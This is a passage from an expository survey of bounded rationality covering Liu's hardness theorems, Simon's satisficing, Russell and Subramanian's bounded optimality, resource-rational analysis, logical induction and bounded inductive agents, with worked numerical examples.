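Guaranteeing an approximately good choice after every signal is no easier. If you always take the umbrella, you get at least 60% of the best available expected utility whatever the signal, since 6 is 60% of 10. Liu's second theorem implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee even 61% unless P = NP.

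In this two-state example, suppose we make two copies of a 3-SAT formula, with the first variable set to true in copy A and false in copy B. A device tries a random assignment of the remaining variables and shows a red light if the assignment satisfies copy A on a rainy day or copy B on a dry one. If only copy A has solutions, a red light proves that it is raining, so the guarantee requires taking the umbrella, and if only copy B has solutions, a red light proves that it is dry, so the guarantee requires leaving the umbrella behind. You can therefore use the advice to choose which copy to keep, and repeat this for each variable to find a solution, as in the argument about estimated probabilities.

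The red light may be so rare that a mistake after it hardly affects average performance. Liu shows that sampling works if the person needs a guarantee of doing well only on average and there are few possible signals. The person can simulate the device many times in each kind of weather and record which action does best after each signal. If the number of possible signals is unrestricted, a further complexity assumption implies that even good average performance is hard to guarantee.

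Liu's theorems rule out a fast general method for Bayesian choice. They do not establish how often real signals are this hard to interpret, because the hard cases depend on a difficult formula built into the signaling device, and an ordinary barometer has no such formula.

### The dispute over ideal norms

Many philosophers accept that ought implies can. If nobody can satisfy Savage's postulates, it seems to follow that nobody ought to, and that Ann did nothing irrational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites Christopher Cherniak's example of a set of 140 independent beliefs. The set has about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations of truth values, and an extremely fast computer would need 20 billion years to check the beliefs for consistency. Some philosophers conclude that complete consistency is the wrong standard for human beliefs.

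Defenders of ideal norms reply that a standard for judging beliefs need not be an instruction to the believer. Even if no student can get every answer right in a long exam, a grader can still use the answer key to tell which papers are better. Jennifer Carr's 2022 defence of ideal theories of rational belief takes this approach. Savage also used the theory modestly, "to police my own decisions for consistency" and to break complicated decisions into simpler ones where possible.

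Another defence compares ideal agents to the frictionless surfaces in introductory physics courses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that physicists later put the friction back in, while many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. It also questions whether we can understand an agent without limits, since an agent that already has every conclusion may not reason at all.

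The defence based on evaluation seems sound, but it does not support the common advice that limited people should try to resemble the ideal. Suppose Ann has no time to compute some remote digit of π. An ideal agent gives the correct digit a probability of 1 and the other nine a probability of 0. Ann could imitate that certainty by giving one digit a probability of 1, or she could give every digit a probability of 1/10. If we score each set of probabilities by its total squared distance from the ideal agent's, the even spread scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9. The confident guess scores 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, which averages 1.8. Ann therefore does better by spreading her probabilities evenly, although no ideal agent would do so.

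The philosopher Ian Hacking wanted a theory that would count Ann's even spread as reasonable. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), a reply to Savage, he observed that the difficulty applies to logical consequence in general, not only to π. He proposed replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Ann can then be coherently unsure about 8,051 until she finds a factor. The bookmaker still wins 60 cents from her, but only by having better information.

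The British statistician I. J. Good likewise held that a probability can change through thinking alone, and later called such probabilities dynamic. In chess, one of his examples, a player who analyses a position sees no new evidence, since all the pieces were in view from the start, but has good reason to revise the probability that White will win. One can then calculate the value of thinking in the same way as the value of looking at the egg, by weighing the expected improvement in the move against the time spent. Neither Good nor Hacking provided a general procedure for setting such probabilities before the calculation is finished, a problem that logical induction later addressed.

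Deciding whether to think longer also takes thought. A player who works out whether another minute of analysis is worthwhile has already used part of that minute, and could first have asked whether that calculation was worth doing, and so on without end. Bounded optimality is one way to stop this regress. It compares complete programs by how well they perform on a given machine, including all the time they spend deliberating.

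## Bounded optimality and resource rationality

Most of the theories so far define a perfect prediction or choice and leave for later how much computation it takes. Another family of theories, which began with Herbert Simon in the 1950s, includes the reasoner's limits in the definition of rationality. The best choice is the best one that this particular reasoner can make in the time available. This definition handles some of Savage's problem cases well, but finding the best way of choosing can be harder than solving the original problem.

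### Simon's satisfactory choices

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people facing complicated choices carry out the calculations of expected utility theory. He proposed a simpler procedure, which he soon named satisficing. A person divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that leads to a satisfactory outcome. For example, someone selling a house might count any offer of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and accept the first one. This threshold, called the aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so the search usually ends.

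Simon tried a version of this procedure on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ variations. Simon looked only for clearly won positions and dropped a move once he found a reply that spoiled it, so he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each position.

The procedure depends on a well-chosen threshold. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and has to accept whatever comes on the third day. The last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above that. This makes the last two days together worth ½ × $17,500 + ½ × $15,000 = $16,250 on average, so the best threshold for the first day is $16,250. The seller has to work backward from the last day, which requires knowing the probabilities of all later offers. Simon noted that few sellers have this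 information. A more realistic seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts, which people find "good enough".

This procedure is easy to carry out, but Simon did not provide a general way to tell which of two such procedures is better.

### From best actions to best programs

Forty years later, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian distinguished four meanings of "rational". The table applies them to a chess program playing under a tournament clock.

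| Notion | What it requires | The chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The best action at every moment | Plays the best move without using any time, which no real machine can do |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually producing the action that was best when the calculation began | Finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | The best combination of calculation and action for each decision | Examines only the positions that lead to the best move it can find in time, but first has to work out which positions those are |
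| Bounded optimality | The best program that the machine can run | Scores the most points on average against its opponents, with all its thinking on the clock |

For a machine M and a set of possible environments E, a bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax(l ∈ L_M) V(l, M, E),

where L_M is the set of programs that M can run. V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs program l, averaged over the environments according to their probabilities. The world keeps changing while the program runs, so a program that thinks for too long lowers its own score. The designer chooses the utility function, and the program need not contain it.

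A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected result in tournament chess, so a bounded-optimal chess program exists. But the definition of bounded optimality doesn't help anyone find it, and Russell and Subramanian could not identify it. Similarly, Shannon's argument shows that every chess position has a definite value but doesn't help anyone find that value in practice.

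The definition gives a sensible answer to Savage's question about a remote digit of π. The best program computes the digit if the prize is worth the computation, and otherwise guesses.

### A mail sorter that can run out of time

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for a simple mail-sorting machine. The machine scans the address on a letter and has until the next one arrives, at an unpredictable time, to send the letter to a bin. It has several neural networks for reading addresses, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine sorts the current letter using the answer from the most accurate network that has finished, or rejects it if none has.

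Suppose a quick network takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The quick network finishes before then for 80% of letters, so it sorts 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of them correctly. The slow network finishes in time for 50%, so it sorts 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% correctly. If the machine runs the quick network and then the slow one, the slow one finishes after 7 seconds. The machine then has only the quick network's answer for 50% of letters and the slow network's answer for 30%, so it sorts 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 57% correctly. A designer who ignored time would choose the slow network alone, which is the worst of these three programs.

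Lists are useful here because the deadline is uncertain. With a known deadline, the best program is the most accurate network that finishes in time. If each second instead lowers utility by a fixed amount c, the best program is the network with the highest accuracy minus c times its running time.

Forty networks can form about a trillion lists ordered by accuracy. For some patterns of arrival, a method that builds the best list from the best shorter lists takes on the order of 40², or 1,600, steps. In a simulation with 40 networks on the same hardware, the best list did about 7% better than the best single network at the most productive arrival rate. Russell and Subramanian also allowed for networks learned from data. If each network is within 1 percentage point of the best one of its speed, and the designer's estimates of accuracy are also within 1 point, the resulting program is within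 3 points of the best.

These programs are optimal only among lists of the available networks. A program that examined the handwriting before choosing a network might do better, but the theorem does not cover it.

### Allowing for a faster machine

A small change in the machine can change which program is best, which makes exact results hard to build on. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there is a constant k such that l, running on a machine k times as fast, does at least as well as any other program on the original machine:

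V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n above some n₀.

Here V* is a program's worst result across all environments of complexity n. Algorithms whose running time is within a constant factor of the best possible are a special case of this definition. The definition allows k to be enormous, like the constants in galactic algorithms, and Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that such a program would then be unsatisfactory.

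When interruptions come at unknown times, a construction with doubling time budgets achieves k = 4. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. Suppose the interruption comes after t seconds. The smallest budget that is at least t is less than 2t, and the budgets up to and including it add up to less than 4t. A machine four times as fast will therefore have completed them by time t. For t = 5, the budgets 1, 2, 4 and 8 add up to 15 seconds, which the faster machine completes in 3.75 seconds.

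In the mail-sorting example, the construction runs the quick network twice and then the slow one. On the original machine, it sorts 51% of letters correctly, compared with 57% for the program designed for those arrival times. On a machine four times as fast, it sorts 80% correctly. With this construction, the designer doesn't need to know when letters arrive, but must either use faster hardware or accept some loss of performance.

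The program also needs a stopping condition. For the mail sorter, it is the arrival of the next letter. If the answer loses value at a constant rate as time passes and nothing interrupts the program, someone has to specify how good an answer must be before the program stops, a threshold that Simon called the aspiration level.

### The value of one more computation

Instead of following a fixed list, an agent can decide as it goes along what to compute next. This is metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. I. J. Good's comparison of the benefit of further thought with its cost becomes a formula:

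value of computation = E[value of the best action afterwards] − value of the best action now − cost of time.

Suppose a chess player thinks that move A wins 60% of the time and move B 55%. Ten minutes of analysis would show that B's real chance is either 80% or 30%, and the player considers these equally likely. After the analysis, the player would choose B in the good case and A in the bad one, for an average of ½ × 80% + ½ × 60% = 70%. The analysis is worth doing if losing ten minutes on the clock lowers the chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points. If the analysis could only change the estimate for B to 58% or 52%, the player would choose A anyway, so the analysis would be worthless.

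Applying this formula exactly can take more work than the original decision. One step of analysis may be useless alone but valuable when combined with the next, so the agent would have to compare whole sequences of steps. If a program can examine any of 30 positions at each of 100 steps, it has about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ sequences to compare before choosing one move. Deciding how long to spend on that comparison leads to the regress described earlier.

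In practice, programmers stop the regress by fixing the policy at some level. A chess program can search to a fixed depth, or search one move deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out. It can also consider only the next computation and stop when the immediate benefit no longer justifies the time. These policies often work well, but they are not guaranteed to be the best.

Under bounded optimality, the designer optimises the program before it runs. This is worthwhile when the program makes many decisions. A year of computing that saves one second on each of a billion letters saves about 32 years. But if the program will make only one decision in one situation, designing the best program is the same problem as finding the best way to think about that decision, so optimising in advance has no advantage.

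Lieder and Griffiths (2020) give a similar answer for people in *Resource-rational analysis*. They propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the optimising, so a person usually only has to apply a simple rule. They add that these processes have limits too, so people's rules are unlikely to be exactly optimal.

### How many possibilities to imagine

Resource-rational analysis applies bounded optimality to the human mind. For a brain B in a situation s, the best heuristic is

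h* = argmax(h ∈ H_B) { E[u(result) | h, s] − E[cost(h)] },

where H_B is the set of heuristics that the brain can carry out, and the cost covers the time and mental resources that the person could have used for something else. A researcher describes a task, assumes a set of mental operations with their costs, derives the best heuristic and compares it with what people do. If the predictions are poor, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

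Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) used this kind of reasoning in *One and Done?* to explain why people often seem to decide after considering only one or two possibilities. In their example, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel imagines how the traffic might be and notes which route would be faster. The driver repeats this k times and takes the route that was faster more often. Each imagined case is a sample from the driver's beliefs.

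Suppose the bridge has a 70% chance of being the better route. A driver who imagines one case chooses correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Imagining three cases raises this to 61%, and a driver who knew the probability would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. The table averages over all possible probabilities, with one second per sample, five seconds per action, and a dollar won for a correct choice or lost for a wrong one.

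| Samples per decision | Correct choices | Decisions in ten minutes | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 120 | $0 |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | $33 |
| 3 | 70% | 75 | $30 |
| 25 | 74% | 20 | $10 |

Even unlimited sampling would make only 75% of choices correct, so most of the benefit comes from the first sample. With these payoffs, Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best when acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. If acting takes 20 seconds, three samples are best. Rules that stop early when the evidence is clear use about as many samples on average.

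People's answers in some experiments fit this account. Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked participants to predict, for example, the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the best Bayesian prediction, but individual answers varied as if each person had thought of only a few cakes. In a study of how people sort objects into categories, the group's average also matched the Bayesian ideal, while most individuals seemed to use only one or a few rules. Other studies found that people choose the likelier option more often when more money is at stake, as expected if they take more samples for important decisions.

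Other results are less favorable. When people judge whether more of the dots on a screen are moving left or right, they collect more evidence than would maximize their earnings. In a planning task that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, but their planning steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time.

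The sampling calculation also assumes that a person can draw each sample from the correct probabilities in a fixed amount of time. But as with belief networks, producing even one such sample can be intractable when the evidence is unusual. The model explains why a few samples may be enough, but not how the brain gets them.

### The work left for the designer

Bounded optimality accounts for the time a program takes to run, but not the work of finding the program. If a machine will face only the ten-item knapsack problem described earlier, its bounded-optimal program prints "items 2, 5 and 8" without any calculation. Someone had to solve the problem first to write that program. The analysis of AIXItl's speed similarly leaves out the initial proof search.

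When memory and running time are limited, a designer could in principle find the best program by trying every one, though even the 8-megabyte computer allows far too many to try. Without limits, finding the best program can be uncomputable. Suppose an agent can take half a point now or wait for a full point that it will receive only if some program Q halts. It should wait if Q halts and take the half point otherwise. Both policies are easy to program, but a general method for choosing the better one would solve the halting problem.

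Even the mail sorter can be hard to optimise. John Binder showed in 1994 that if a designer can only look up the arrival probabilities one at a time, any method that always finds the best list needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case. A nearly optimal list is much easier to find.

A defender can reply that engineers rarely need the best program. Bounded optimality at least lets them compare two programs by running both on the actual machine and measuring the results. The theory also judges programs by their average performance, which can be much easier to achieve than a guarantee for every case, as in Liu's results on interpreting signals.

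However, the average depends on how likely each environment is, and someone has to supply those probabilities. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues object that people cannot specify trustworthy probabilities when they decide whom to marry or which job to take. Lieder and Griffiths's formula can average over all the environments that fit a person's limited information, but the weights in that average are also a prior, so the analyst, instead of the person, now has to solve Savage's problem of choosing a small world.

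### Standards that depend on the machine

The best program for one machine may be a poor one for another. Lieder and Griffiths point out that a memory strategy for someone who can hold seven items in mind could be disastrous for someone who can hold only four. Russell and Subramanian speculated that the best designs would stay much the same over a fairly wide range of machines, except those so small that every change matters or powerful enough to compute perfect choices. However, when Finzi and colleagues allowed enough computing power on rule 54, the best kind of network changed.

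Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, regards this dependence as a strength. If ought implies can, what an agent ought to do depends on what it can do. A judgment about rationality is then a conditional claim that, given the agent's limits and what it means for things to go well for the agent, a certain way of proceeding is the best available. The utilities need not be the agent's own. A biologist can use evolutionary fitness, an engineer can define utilities for a task, and a moral philosopher can use a measure of what is objectively good. Icard also gives a political reason for including limits. Policies based on an idea of rationality that ignores severe resource shortages may make existing inequities worse.

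Someone who defends ideal norms could accept all of this as advice and still keep the ideal as the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with arithmetic. Peano's axioms define correct addition for everyone, but nobody would use them to teach children to add, and a good curriculum for children differs from one for adults. The distinction fits the mail sorter less well than it fits addition. A sum has the same correct answer however long it takes to find, but running only the most accurate network sorts fewer letters correctly. If a designer wants letters sorted correctly, the program that correctly sorts the most seems to be the right standard as well as the right advice.

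### Costs chosen after the fact

An analyst who can freely choose the penalties for computation can make any behaviour look optimal. If someone keeps paying for a gym and never goes, the analyst can assume that cancelling takes more mental effort than saving the fees is worth. The same method works for any behaviour if the analyst assigns it no penalty and assigns every alternative an extremely large one. Leike and Hutter found a similar problem with AIXI, which will follow almost any computable policy given a suitable choice of universal machine.

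Resource-rational analysis is vulnerable to this problem because researchers are supposed to revise their assumptions about the resources that thinking uses when a prediction fails. In another commentary, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs warn of "just-so" theorizing. They note that models of memory, attention and reasoning each assume a different kind of limit. They propose using the same limit in all of them, a cap on how much information a mental representation can carry.

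Lieder and Griffiths reply that the brain's limits are real and measurable, so claims about them can be false. They recommend measuring processing speed or memory capacity independently. If researchers have to estimate a cost from behaviour, they should test the model on findings it was not designed to explain. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that such measurements are still difficult, which makes the models hard to refute in practice. They present the approach mainly as a way to generate hypotheses, and write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

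At least one model has passed a test of this kind. In 2017, Lieder and colleagues used a computer to search for the best heuristic for choosing among several bets in a task where participants had to click to reveal each possible payoff. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more probable than the others, the search produced a heuristic that nobody had described before. Someone using it checks only what each bet pays in the most probable outcome and takes the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this heuristic specifically in the kind of problem for which it is optimal. This is better evidence than fitting a model's penalty for computation to known behaviour, because the prediction could have failed. As of 2020, however, researchers had applied such automatic searches only to laboratory tasks with a simple and fully known structure.

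## Logical induction, a computable theory of uncertainty about mathematics

Hacking and Good held that a person can reasonably be unsure about a calculation. Under Hacking's proposal, Ann can doubt whether 8,051 is prime, but she could also be 99% sure for no reason, and neither Hacking nor Good provided a general way to choose the probabilities. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed one in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their method assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities as a theorem prover works through proofs. Unlike Solomonoff induction, the method is computable, but it is far too slow to use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run.

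### A market in mathematical statements

By the usual standard, Ann was irrational because a bookmaker who could factor numbers could take her money, no matter how much computing the factoring took. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this standard. They consider only betting strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time, and they count a bettor as irrational only if such a strategy can win an unlimited amount from her while risking a limited one.

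In logical induction, every statement is a stock, and a share in it is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement on a given day, meaning one round of calculation, is the price at which anyone may buy or sell shares. A theorem prover adds to a list of established statements each day. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a program that works out an order for day n in time polynomial in n. The size of the order may depend on past and current prices.

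A trader's shares have a value under each labelling of statements as true or false that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything on the prover's list so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all such labellings, never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no polynomial-time trader exploit it.

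Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, the prover establishes the statement on day 10, and a trader buys one share every day. By day 9, the trader has spent $4.50 and could still lose it all. From day 10 on, every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader's profit is 50 cents a share, or $500 after 1,000 days. The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its profit grows without limit, so this market fails the test.

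A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once the prover has established "A or B", those shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only when a proof appeared, it would merely predict which statements are provable. Valuing shares by the remaining labellings gives even unprovable statements sensible prices, so that the prices of A and "not A" add up to $1 in the long run.

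Traders must also vary their orders continuously as prices change. Otherwise some statements would have no stable price. For example, a trader might buy the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so that the trader buys or sells at every price. If a small change in price can cause only a small change in the order, a trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones will neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

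### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm builds a market around the traders it has to withstand:

1. List all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. Each pair is a trader. If the program does not produce a valid order within its limit, the trader does nothing that day. The kth trader on the list starts on day k.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down each copy's orders so that it cannot lose more than its budget under any remaining labelling.
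3. Combine all the copies into one firm. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^−(k+b).
4. Find prices for the day at which the firm cannot gain more than 2^−n dollars, whatever the truth turns out to be.

The weights serve the same purpose as in Solomonoff's mixture. A copy with budget b loses at most b dollars, so the weighted losses of all the copies add up to at most $2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited profits, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of them. But the firm's total gain over all days is less than $1 (the sum of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), so no trader can exploit the market.

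The proof that suitable prices exist uses a rule for adjusting any list of prices. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, and cuts off the results at 0 and 1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with prices, so does the adjusted list, and a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list unchanged. If the firm would buy shares in a statement at the unchanged prices, their price must already be $1, since otherwise the rule would raise it. A share is never worth more than $1, so the firm cannot gain by buying. Similarly, it can sell only at a price of zero, which gives it no gain either.

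For example, suppose one part of the firm orders 3 × (0.9 − p) shares of a statement at price p, and another part orders 0.1 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. The orders total 2.8 − 4p, which is zero at p = 0.7. This price is an average of the two parts' estimates, 0.9 and 0.1, weighted by how strongly each part trades.

Brouwer's theorem does not provide the prices, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that works. With 20 statements and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ lists, and each can require checking about a million labellings. A computer that checks 10¹⁸ labellings a second would need about 4 × 10²⁰ years to check them all. By day 20, whole cents may not be precise enough, because the firm's possible gain must be below a millionth of a dollar.

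Useful traders may also join very late. If the list goes through programs in order of length, a trader with a 100-bit program joins after about 10³⁰ days. Someone who knew which traders mattered could list them first, but the theory gives no guidance on the order, just as Solomonoff's theory gives none on the choice of universal machine.

### What logical inductors learn

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner who is unsure about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have only two, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow.

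As a result, the price of every statement converges to a limit. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they give probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every statement the axioms refute, and obey the usual rules of probability for the rest.

Coherence in the limit is not impressive by itself, since part of it can be achieved by giving every statement a probability of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof is found. Logical inductors also learn to predict patterns in which statements are true, long before those statements are proved. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though there is no general proof that it does. The statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" takes little time to write down, but verifying it by running the program might take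 longer than the age of the universe. A logical inductor's probability for the nth such statement on day n still approaches 1. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the verification, make more than 5 cents and repeat this forever. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who starts to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

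Logical induction gives a similar answer to Savage's problem with remote digits of π. Suppose a sequence of positions grows too fast for anyone to compute the digits in time, and the nth statement is that the digit at the nth position is a 7. Suppose also that one in ten of these statements is true, both overall and in every infinite subsequence that a trader could select using efficient calculations and market prices. Then the inductor's probability for the nth statement on day n approaches 1/10. If the price kept returning to 8 cents, a trader who bought at that price would earn an average of 2 cents a share, and would limit its risk by holding at most one unsettled share at a time. The same reasoning applies to the other nine digits, so Ann's even spread of probabilities follows from the criterion. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the digits of π are this unpredictable.

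Logical inductors also learn how statements are related. If a program can efficiently list an endless series of groups of seven statements, with exactly three true in each group, the seven probabilities in each new group come to add up to about 3, even while it is unclear which three are true. The price of the statement that refers to its own price approaches 50 cents and stays so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by answering at random, but these prices, unlike the oracles' answers, are computable.

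If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its final probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. This probability is at least a constant times 2^−κ, where κ is the length of the shortest program that prints the statement. The final probabilities are also as general as Solomonoff's predictor, in that they never fall below a fixed fraction of its probabilities. This doesn't contradict Putnam's argument, because no program can compute the final probabilities exactly.

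A computable method's probabilities for arithmetical statements must be incoherent at every finite stage. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that several natural ways of assigning these probabilities produce values that no program can compute. If a program could compute coherent probabilities, it could go through all the statements of arithmetic and accept each one or its negation, always keeping the probability of everything accepted so far above zero. The result would be a consistent, computable list that settles every arithmetical question, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. Logical inductors can be computed because their probabilities approach coherence without ever reaching it.

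This also explains one of the five missing properties, that a reasoner should become certain of a general law after seeing every instance of it confirmed. No computable method can have this property and also be coherent in the limit.

### No guarantee for any particular day

The criterion doesn't constrain what a logical inductor believes on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if its prices are changed on finitely many days, and give the example of setting every probability to zero on the 23rd day. It would also satisfy the criterion if the first 10¹⁰⁰ days of prices were replaced with random numbers, because a trader can make only a finite profit from finitely many bad days.

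We also cannot calculate, in general, how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any statement and any threshold below $1, and give a day after which the statement's price would stay above that threshold if the statement were a theorem. We could then decide whether a statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while also searching for a price at or below some threshold after that threshold's day. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a statement that is not a theorem eventually stays a fixed distance below $1. This would give us a general method for deciding what is provable, which is impossible. The argument applies to every logical inductor, however efficient its code, but it leaves open whether useful waiting times exist for narrower families of statements.

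Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and mention its "abysmal runtime". A version that had to withstand only linear-time traders would be faster, but it would miss more patterns. They also point out that the algorithm cannot be directed at a question someone cares about, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It therefore does not answer Savage's other question, whether a digit of π is worth computing.

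### From beliefs to repeated decisions

Using a logical inductor's probabilities to maximise expected utility is difficult when an agent can predict its own choice, because it then needs sensible beliefs about what would follow from options it will not take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) therefore applies the market idea directly to choices. Some designs for updateless agents include logical inductors despite this difficulty.

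They assume that an agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it picks one of finitely many options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximise only the current reward and ignores effects on later rounds. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its own estimates of its rewards are not too high on average.
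- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have tested it often enough to justify rejecting it. The total reward from following the hypothesis must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a known sum x or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1. The hypothesis "take x and expect x" always predicts its reward correctly, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. If the digits are unpredictable, the hypothesis "bet and expect slightly less than ½" predicts less than betting earns on average, so the estimates must also approach ½ or more. Since the estimates cannot be too high on average, the agent must earn at least as much as it estimates on average. It can do that only by betting when x is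 below ½ and taking x when it is above ½, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

The theory also handles a choice that makes the standard theory contradict itself. One option gives a reward of ½. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew which option its program would choose should prefer the other. An inductive agent receives 0 whenever it chooses the second option, and it learns to choose the first.

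To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and earns 0.5 loses 0.4 each time, so it soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances, so one that has run out can bid again.

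This agent takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it considers. If they take on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) times a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. Except in trivial cases, no agent can avoid such a factor, much as no polynomial-time predictor can learn every polynomial-time sequence.

Each round is fast, but the number of rounds can be enormous. In the paper's example schedule, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the millionth hypothesis can earn 0.9 but must first outbid a reliable rival that promises ½. Saving enough to do so takes a number of rounds with more than 200 billion digits. A more generous schedule of 1/(√n × i²), which also meets the paper's conditions, reduces this to about 6 × 10²² rounds.

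Oesterheld and colleagues offer no theory of how best to spend ten hours of computing on a given problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. They write that "such a theory cannot exist" and settle for learning in the limit. Compared with bounded optimality, their theory gains a general recipe for building agents but loses any guarantee about performance at a particular time. It also makes weak predictions about games. When two such agents play each other repeatedly, they can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee by itself, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

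### Wyeth's objection and the aim of the theory

Logical induction is highly regarded in its field. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still presents it as an answer to the problem. Cole Wyeth, who worked on reflective oracles, is more doubtful. In *Paradigms for computation*, Wyeth reports never having seen a theory of logical uncertainty achieve top results on a practical benchmark. Wyeth finds the idea promising but is unsure whether an algorithm derived from the theory would beat methods only loosely inspired by it.

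A defender can reply that benchmarks are the wrong test. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and compared them with Solomonoff induction, not with working methods for belief networks. They wanted to define good reasoning about mathematics for a reasoner who cannot work out every consequence, and by that measure they achieved a good deal. Before 2016, it was not clear that any computable method could learn so many kinds of pattern and also hold accurate beliefs about itself, and a proof can settle that question without a benchmark.

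However, the logical induction criterion cannot be used to grade imperfect reasoners, because every finite record of probabilities is compatible with it. If two forecasters each publish probabilities for a thousand conjectures, the criterion cannot rank them, although an ordinary score such as log loss can once enough of the conjectures have been settled.

Garrabrant and colleagues also hoped that the theory would eventually lead to useful algorithms, and Wyeth's remark is more relevant to that hope. They described ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models and often work well, as the practical counterpart of Solomonoff's mixture. This resemblance does not show that the theory produced the methods. They also suggested an experiment in which researchers would pick a narrow area of mathematics and a small set of fast traders, then use gradient descent to find approximately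 stable prices instead of searching through every list. The researchers could then measure whether those prices are consistent with logical relationships that no single trader was designed to track. The idea was still untested in 2016.

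## Nash equilibrium, a solution that exists but is hard to find

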